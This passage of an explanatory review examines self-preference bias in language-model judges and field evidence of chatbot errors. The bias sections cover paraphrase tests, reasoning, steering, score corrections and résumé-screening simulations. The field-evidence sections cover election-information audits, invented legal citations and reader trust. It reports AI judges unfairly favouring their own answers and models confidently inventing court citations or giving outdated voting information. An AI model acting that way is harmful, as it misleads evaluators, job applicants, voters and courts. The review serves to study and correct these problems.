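When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style, judges picked out their own answers more often and cast more undeserved self-votes. The researchers had expected this stronger disguise to work better. They attribute the result to judges choosing the answer they agree with when there is no difference in style to go by. For example, a judge that gives Sydney as Australia's capital will still prefer Sydney to Canberra, however the two answers are worded. Paraphrasing could also weaken the rival's argument, and judges that wrote neither answer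 could be used to test for this.

In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, so that the judge saw its own wrong option with the rival's explanation and the rival's right option with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the right option, and the two weaker ones less likely. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favour text they wrote, even when it argues against their earlier choice. But stronger models probably write better explanations, so a judge that preferred good explanations, whoever wrote them, would produce the same pattern.

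The disguise also worked on short Python programs by two Llama models. The researchers rewrote each judge's own code in a different style and checked that it gave the same test results. The judges then recognized their own code less often, and when it was wrong, they more often preferred the rival's code. Either disguise requires an extra model call for each answer, and rewritten code needs to be tested again.

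### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons through a question before voting might correct its mistake or produce new arguments for it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that step-by-step reasoning reduced undeserved self-votes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the test with five judges and added the stand-in control. The next table averages its published results over these judges.

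| Test | Votes for own inferior answer, no reasoning | With reasoning | Excess over stand-ins, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56% | 60% | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Competition mathematics | 38% | 37% | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Python programs | 31% | 29% | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |

Undeserved self-votes alone would lead to the wrong conclusion on both MMLU and mathematics. On MMLU, undeserved self-votes rose but the excess fell for all five judges. The judges voted for wrong answers more often overall, but their own wrong answers had less of an advantage. The researchers describe this result as a rise in self-preference, which is true of undeserved self-votes but not of the excess. On mathematics, undeserved self-votes hardly changed while the excess quadrupled, mainly because of two Qwen models.

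Nine of the 15 combinations of judge and test had a statistically significant excess without reasoning, and seven had one with it. The runs with and without reasoning also differ in their number of comparisons, by up to a factor of twelve, so they may weight particular questions and rivals differently. The evidence supports the researchers' view that reasoning helps inconsistently.

More reasoning does not clearly reduce self-preference in newer models. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. GPT-5's self-preference ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 with no trend. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at every other setting, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the ratio can also rise when a judge gets better at catching other models' failures. Yang and colleagues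 asked the four judges with the strongest self-preference to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, which sometimes slightly increased the bias.

Reasoning often makes a judge more accurate, so it can still be worth the extra time and computation, but evaluators should not rely on it to make the judge neutral.

### Steering the judge

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by steering, the method Zhao and colleagues used to lower stated confidence. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families decided by majority vote which summary was better. Comparing Llama's votes with the majority's gave the researchers examples of undeserved self-votes, deserved self-votes and correct votes for the rival.

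The researchers calculated the steering direction in two ways. The first subtracted the model's average internal activity during biased verdicts from its average during unbiased ones. The second started from examples of undeserved self-votes and adjusted a direction step by step until it made the correct verdict more likely. They built each direction twice, once from prompts that named each summary's author and once from prompts that didn't. For comparison, they trained the model on examples of good and bad verdicts, a method called direct preference optimisation.

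The table shows how many votes of each kind changed. The last column applies these rates to 100 invented comparisons. In these, the judge originally casts 20 undeserved votes for itself, 50 deserved ones and 30 correct votes for the rival, so 80 verdicts are right.

| Method | Undeserved self-votes changed | Deserved self-votes changed | Correct votes for the rival changed | Right verdicts out of 100 |
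|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 80 |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |
| Adjusted direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 49 |
| Average difference, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% | 47 |

The 97% reduction in undeserved self-votes is much less impressive given the results in the other columns. With the average-difference method, the model mostly voted against itself, choosing its rival's summary in at least 77% of cases of every kind, including those where its own was better. The adjusted direction changed about half of the correct verdicts, whichever summary they favoured. Preference training corrected only half of the undeserved self-votes but did little harm to the other verdicts. On similar examples, it gives more correct verdicts than steering unless undeserved self-votes make up nearly half of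 the total or more.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference. It changed none of the undeserved self-votes but, according to the paper, it changed all of the deserved ones and 88% of the correct votes for the rival. In the invented example, the judge would then be right in only about 4 of 100 comparisons, which is an unlikely result of a warning. The 100% and 88% may instead be the shares of votes that stayed the same, in which case the warning did very little.

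The study covers one judge on one task and lacks a control that uses inferior summaries from other models. Several of its researchers later worked on *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which warns that remedies developed without such a control may target the wrong cause. A direct test would be to steer the judge while it compares two summaries by other models. If steering affects only self-preference, its verdicts should hardly change.

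Steering adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, so it isn't available to users of most commercial judges.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

An evaluator can also adjust a judge's scores without changing the judge. If the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimates a judge's self-bias at 0.25, the evaluator subtracts 0.25 from the average score the judge gave its own answers. This can correct a ranking, but it cannot identify which individual verdicts were wrong. It also requires human ratings, and it can penalise a good model whose quality the raters missed.

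Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, avoid human ratings by using the consensus of several judges. They start from Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K determines how much one comparison changes the ratings. When two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so with the usual K of 32 the winner gains 16 points. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to set K separately for each comparison and to replace the result of 1 or 0 with a value in between. With a K of 10 and a result of 0.8, the winner would gain only 3 points.

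The network takes as input numerical representations of the two answers being compared and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can give less weight to a verdict when the winning answer resembles the judge's own. The researchers trained it with 450,000 verdicts on Arena-Hard prompts to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

Before the correction, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was from 15% lower to 4% higher. This comparison does use other judges as a control, but the network's training rewarded it for exactly this kind of agreement. A better test is agreement with people on 100 new prompts:

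| Ratings | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, average judge | 194 | 0.65 |
| Corrected, average judge | 71 | 0.81 |
| Corrected without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

In the third row, where Zhang and colleagues removed all information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but agreed with people less than before any correction. Greater agreement among judges is therefore not evidence that their ratings have become fairer. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the correction may strengthen a preference that most judges share, such as a liking for long answers.

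The plain average of ten judges matched human ratings better than the corrected judges did, so an evaluator who already has verdicts from ten judges should average them. The network could be useful to someone who can run many judges once, to train it, but only one on each new test. That judge would still have to answer every prompt itself, because the network compares the judge's answer with the candidates'.

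### What an evaluator can do today

When an answer key or tests for a program exist, an evaluator should use them instead of a judge's opinion. This removes self-preference and most other judging errors. If a judge still has to read the answers, its prompt should include the key.

For open-ended work, the next step is to exclude candidates and related models from judging, and to check which models generated the candidates' training data. This takes little effort if a good outside judge is available. It prevents judges from voting for their own text, though a judge may still make the same mistakes as a candidate.

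A panel of judge models is worth the extra model calls when a ranking is close. Using three or five accurate judges from different model families reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, and the evaluator can exclude each judge from scoring its own family's answers. Candidates then have slightly different panels, so the evaluator has to correct for how strictly each judge scores. If removing one judge changes the order of two models, the data do not support ranking one above the other.

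Sometimes a developer has to use a judge from the same model family as a candidate, for example because private data cannot leave the company. In that case, rubrics are safer than pairwise comparisons, which showed much more self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests. Replacing a few words in every candidate's answers with synonyms may reduce self-preference a little further. The judge should not do this rewriting, given the results with paraphrases.

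Such a developer should also measure the judge's excess on the actual task by comparing how it judges its own losing answers and other models' losing answers to the same questions. If the differences vary as much as in the earlier example, the standard error is 5 points with 100 questions and 2.5 points with 400. A hundred questions are enough to detect an excess of 20 points, which some judges showed on MMLU, but not an excess of 5. The developer can then use the same questions to check whether a new prompt, a reasoning setting or a disguise reduces the excess or only the judge's general error rate.

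## Evidence from hiring, courts and everyday use

When questions have known answers, a developer can measure how much a model acting as a judge unduly favors its own answers. An employer who screens job applications with a model cannot check its choices this way, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Evidence from outside benchmarks therefore comes from simulations of how self-preference might affect hiring, and from real mistakes documented by fact-checkers, auditors and courts. These records usually do not include how confident the model was.

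### Résumés by people and by the judge

Many applicants now write their résumés with a language model, and many employers use one to read them, so a model may end up judging its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favor their own writing in this setting. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written on the website LiveCareer before language models were widely used. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary of 30 to 80 words for every résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then saw its own summary and the person's, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

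The researchers subtracted the share of pairs in which a judge chose the person's summary from the share in which it chose its own. GPT-4o's margin of 97.6 points means it chose its own in 98.8% of pairs. They then used a regression to adjust for measurable differences in the writing, such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé. In a second version of the experiment, the models polished the person's summary instead of writing a new one.

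| Judge | Margin for its own summary | After adjustment | Polished summaries, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

Part of these very large margins may be justified. The two full résumés in each pair have identical qualifications, as Xu, Li and Jiang say, but the judge saw only the summaries. In one example, the applicant's summary said they wanted a customer service job and were friendly and analytical. The models' versions added a university degree, fluency in Twi and high customer-satisfaction ratings, all taken from further down the résumé. A judge asked for the stronger candidate has good reason to choose the summary that mentions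 a degree, whoever wrote it. The adjustment accounts for style and overlap, but not for which qualifications each summary mentions.

Polishing leaves less room for new facts, and GPT-4o's adjusted margin for polished versions was 48.7 points, down from 81.9. Polishing is also closer to what many applicants do, so the last column probably better reflects practice.

Eighteen people also judged samples of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary over the applicant's, even where the human raters thought the applicant's was better. This comparison is stronger evidence of an unearned advantage than the regression is, although each rater saw only 30 pairs.

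### A taste for machine-written text

A model judge that prefers its own summary to a person's may prefer text by language models in general. To test for this broader preference, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) in *AI–AI bias* had several models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one item described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more often than a small group of people who saw the same kind of pairs.

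Self-preference is narrower than a general preference for machine text, because it requires a judge to favour its own text over another model's text of the same quality. Suppose a judge picks its own summary over a person's in 90% of pairs and another model's summary over the person's in 87%. The judge strongly prefers machine text, but at most 3 percentage points are self-preference. Job applicants can benefit from a general preference for machine text by using any good model, but to benefit from self-preference they have to guess which model the employer uses. Choosing a judge from another company would help with self-preference but do little about the general preference.

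Xu, Li and Jiang had three models judge their own summaries against one another's, so each pair of models was judged twice, once by each model in the pair. The table shows the unadjusted margins in points. The study did not have models compare a person's summary with another model's.

| Summaries by | Verdict of the first model | Verdict of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, new | DeepSeek by 28 | DeepSeek by 39 |
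| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, new | DeepSeek by 69 | DeepSeek by 7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, new | GPT-4o by 45 | Llama by 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, polished | DeepSeek by 52 | DeepSeek by 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, polished | DeepSeek by 29 | Llama by 2 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, polished | Llama by 50 | Llama by 60 |

In four of the six rows, both models chose the same winner, so one of them preferred its rival's summaries to its own. In the other two, Llama was close to indifferent. When the models wrote new summaries, GPT-4o showed the largest preference for its own over those written by people, yet it favored DeepSeek's over its own more strongly than DeepSeek did. When the models only polished existing summaries, GPT-4o preferred both rivals' versions to its own. Most of its apparent self-preference against people therefore looks like a general preference for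 machine-written summaries, or a correct judgment that they contain more information.

Some self-preference may remain. DeepSeek favoured itself over Llama by a much larger margin than Llama favoured DeepSeek, and after adjustment it still favoured its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. But Llama's small margins could also come from choosing by position, because the researchers showed each pair in only one order. With human ratings as the reference, none of the three models showed a significant preference for itself over another model, but the samples were too small to settle the question. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o could lie anywhere between −22 and +47 points.

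This agrees with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which found that most of a judge's undeserved votes for its own answers were matched by similar votes for other models' answers.

### Simulated shortlists

To estimate how self-preference affects hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated a first round of screening in 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. In each run, they drew five applicants and entered each one twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge then picked four of the ten résumés. A judge with no preference would pick two of each kind on average. The researchers repeated this 30 times per occupation.

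They report that applicants who used the same model as the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting and the smallest in agriculture and the car trade. This wording understates the result, because their chart plots the difference in percentage points between model-written and human-written résumés. If these are shares of the four shortlist places, a gap of 60 points means 3.2 places for model-written résumés and 0.8 for human-written ones, or four times as many. A gap of 23 points means about 2.5 places against 1.5.

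These shortlists came from a simulation, and no employer used them. Unlike a real applicant pool, half the résumés came from the judging model and none from any other model. If most applicants already use some model, the remaining advantage depends on how the judging models rate one another's text, and those preferences were smaller and more mixed. The simulation also had no recruiter reading the shortlisted or rejected résumés.

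The researchers tried two remedies. They told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to consider only its quality. They also combined the judge's vote with those of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little preference for their own summaries.

| Judge | Adjusted margin over people | With the instruction | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
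| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote reduced the margin more, but adding two judges that vote at random would also have halved it. If the large model picks its own summary in 91% of pairs and the other two votes are random, the panel picks that summary in 0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 70.5% of pairs, which lowers the margin from 82 to 41 points. Small models may have little self-preference because they are poor at telling good summaries from bad ones. If so, an employer who added them to the panel would also reject more good applicants. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the panel agrees with human raters more often than the single judge does.

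The instruction is very easy to add, and its large effect on Llama makes it worth trying. But its results also need to be checked against human verdicts, because a judge can reach a margin of zero by preferring human-written summaries that are worse.

### Public chatbots asked the same questions every day

Studies of public chatbots test the products that people use, including any web search and hidden instructions, whereas AA-Omniscience makes models answer from memory. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first results of one such study in October 2026. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against their own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter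 ID and support for asylum seekers.

The markers used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. Consistency means that it gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rephrases the question.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and that none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information as current. Several also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

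Asking a chatbot the same question on different days resembles the repeated sampling that researchers use to measure confidence. A person who asks only once can't tell whether the answer would have been different on another day. The comparison is imperfect, because the answer may also change when the developer updates the chatbot or when its search finds a new page. Checking for changes also misses mistakes that the chatbot makes every time, such as giving England's rule for the whole UK.

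The subtitle of Full Fact's report refers to a "confidence problem", and its evidence is that wrong or incomplete answers lacked the caveats they needed. This is overconfidence in the everyday sense, the kind users encounter, but it can't be compared with an ECE because Full Fact did not ask the chatbots for a confidence level or calculate one.

The choice of questions also affects such results. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in 2026 in which models made dozens of major errors when they assessed false claims. The October questions included simple facts, and the results were better.

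*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger audit of 151,872 answers that seven AI products gave to common voter questions about 63 races in the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NPR. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

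Unlike most field evidence, this audit has a known number of questions, so it yields an error rate. It doesn't measure overconfidence, because it checked how accurate the answers were, not how sure the chatbots were. The differences between products show that the same level of trust in all chatbots can be badly wrong for a particular one. A voter who gave every answer an 86% chance of being right would be about right on average, but too cautious with ChatGPT and far too trusting of Claude.

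### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers and people who represent themselves have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases a language model made up. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, mostly fake citations. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some judicial decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

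| Date | Cases on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The list tripled in less than ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025. Vaquill (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases on the list in October came from the United States.

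These cases are good evidence of harm because in nearly all of them a court found the material in the filing false. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in a January ruling that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes her ruling and adds that the list of cases is crowd-sourced and so can't be definitive.

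The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a language model. Two thousand bad filings would be 1% of 200,000 but 0.01% of 20 million. The count is also incomplete, because many lawyers catch invented cases before filing, and some invented cases get past both the opponent and the judge. The list may have grown because more lawyers use AI, because courts check more carefully or because more people send cases to Charlotin. It could therefore keep growing even if models invent fewer citations.

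To measure how often a tool hallucinates, researchers have to give it a fixed set of questions and check every answer. Magesh and colleagues did this for leading legal research tools, which look up real documents before they answer, and found hallucinations 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That rate applies only to their questions and the tools of that time, and it is weak evidence of how often false citations reach a court.

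Court decisions also seldom establish how sure the model was. A citation with a case name, volume and page number looks certain whatever probability the model gave it. In most of these cases, the model's error caused damage only because a person also made the mistake of trusting the citation without looking it up.

### Readers' trust in wording and length

Surveys suggest that such trust is common. In BBC research quoted in Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The consumer organisation Which? gave ChatGPT the second-lowest score in its test of AI tools, although almost half of the AI users it surveyed used ChatGPT. The tools' mistakes included a wrong allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. People may have chosen ChatGPT for reasons other than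 accuracy, and a survey answer does not show what someone does with a particular reply.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On average, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own token probabilities did.

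The researchers then varied the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, even though answers with longer explanations were no more accurate. Words of doubt or certainty also changed how likely people thought an answer was to be correct. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's token probabilities, so that less probable answers came with more doubtful language, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

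This fits Kumaran's finding that token probabilities predict correctness better than a verbal grade. It may also help explain why the reward models Leng and colleagues tested preferred confident replies, since those models learn from human choices. The experiment with readers supports only part of that explanation, because nobody trained a model on the readers' judgments.

The experiment was also partly artificial, because participants had to judge answers without looking anything up. In practice, a lawyer can search for a case and a voter can check a deadline, although the experiment's results explain why they might not.

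### Records that would settle more

Field studies can show errors in finished products and the losses that follow, which benchmarks can't. But researchers can seldom tell whether the cause was missing knowledge, an old web page, overconfidence or a careless user. To measure overconfidence in use, they would need to record the chatbot's confidence in every answer, or at least rate how firmly it worded each one, and check every answer, including those nobody complained about. An audit like the one on the midterms could add confidence or wording ratings to the answers it has already checked.

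To measure self-preference in hiring, an employer would need to know which model, if any, helped write each résumé. It could then have judge models from two companies score all the résumés, and check whether each judge favours applicants who used its own model more than the other judge does. To learn whether this bias makes it miss good applicants, the employer would also have to interview some applicants at random, regardless of their scores. Self-preference can have little effect on the outcome. GPT-5's extra points on HealthBench, for example, did not change its rank. The effect can matter more in hiring, where one point can decide who gets the last place on a four-person shortlist.
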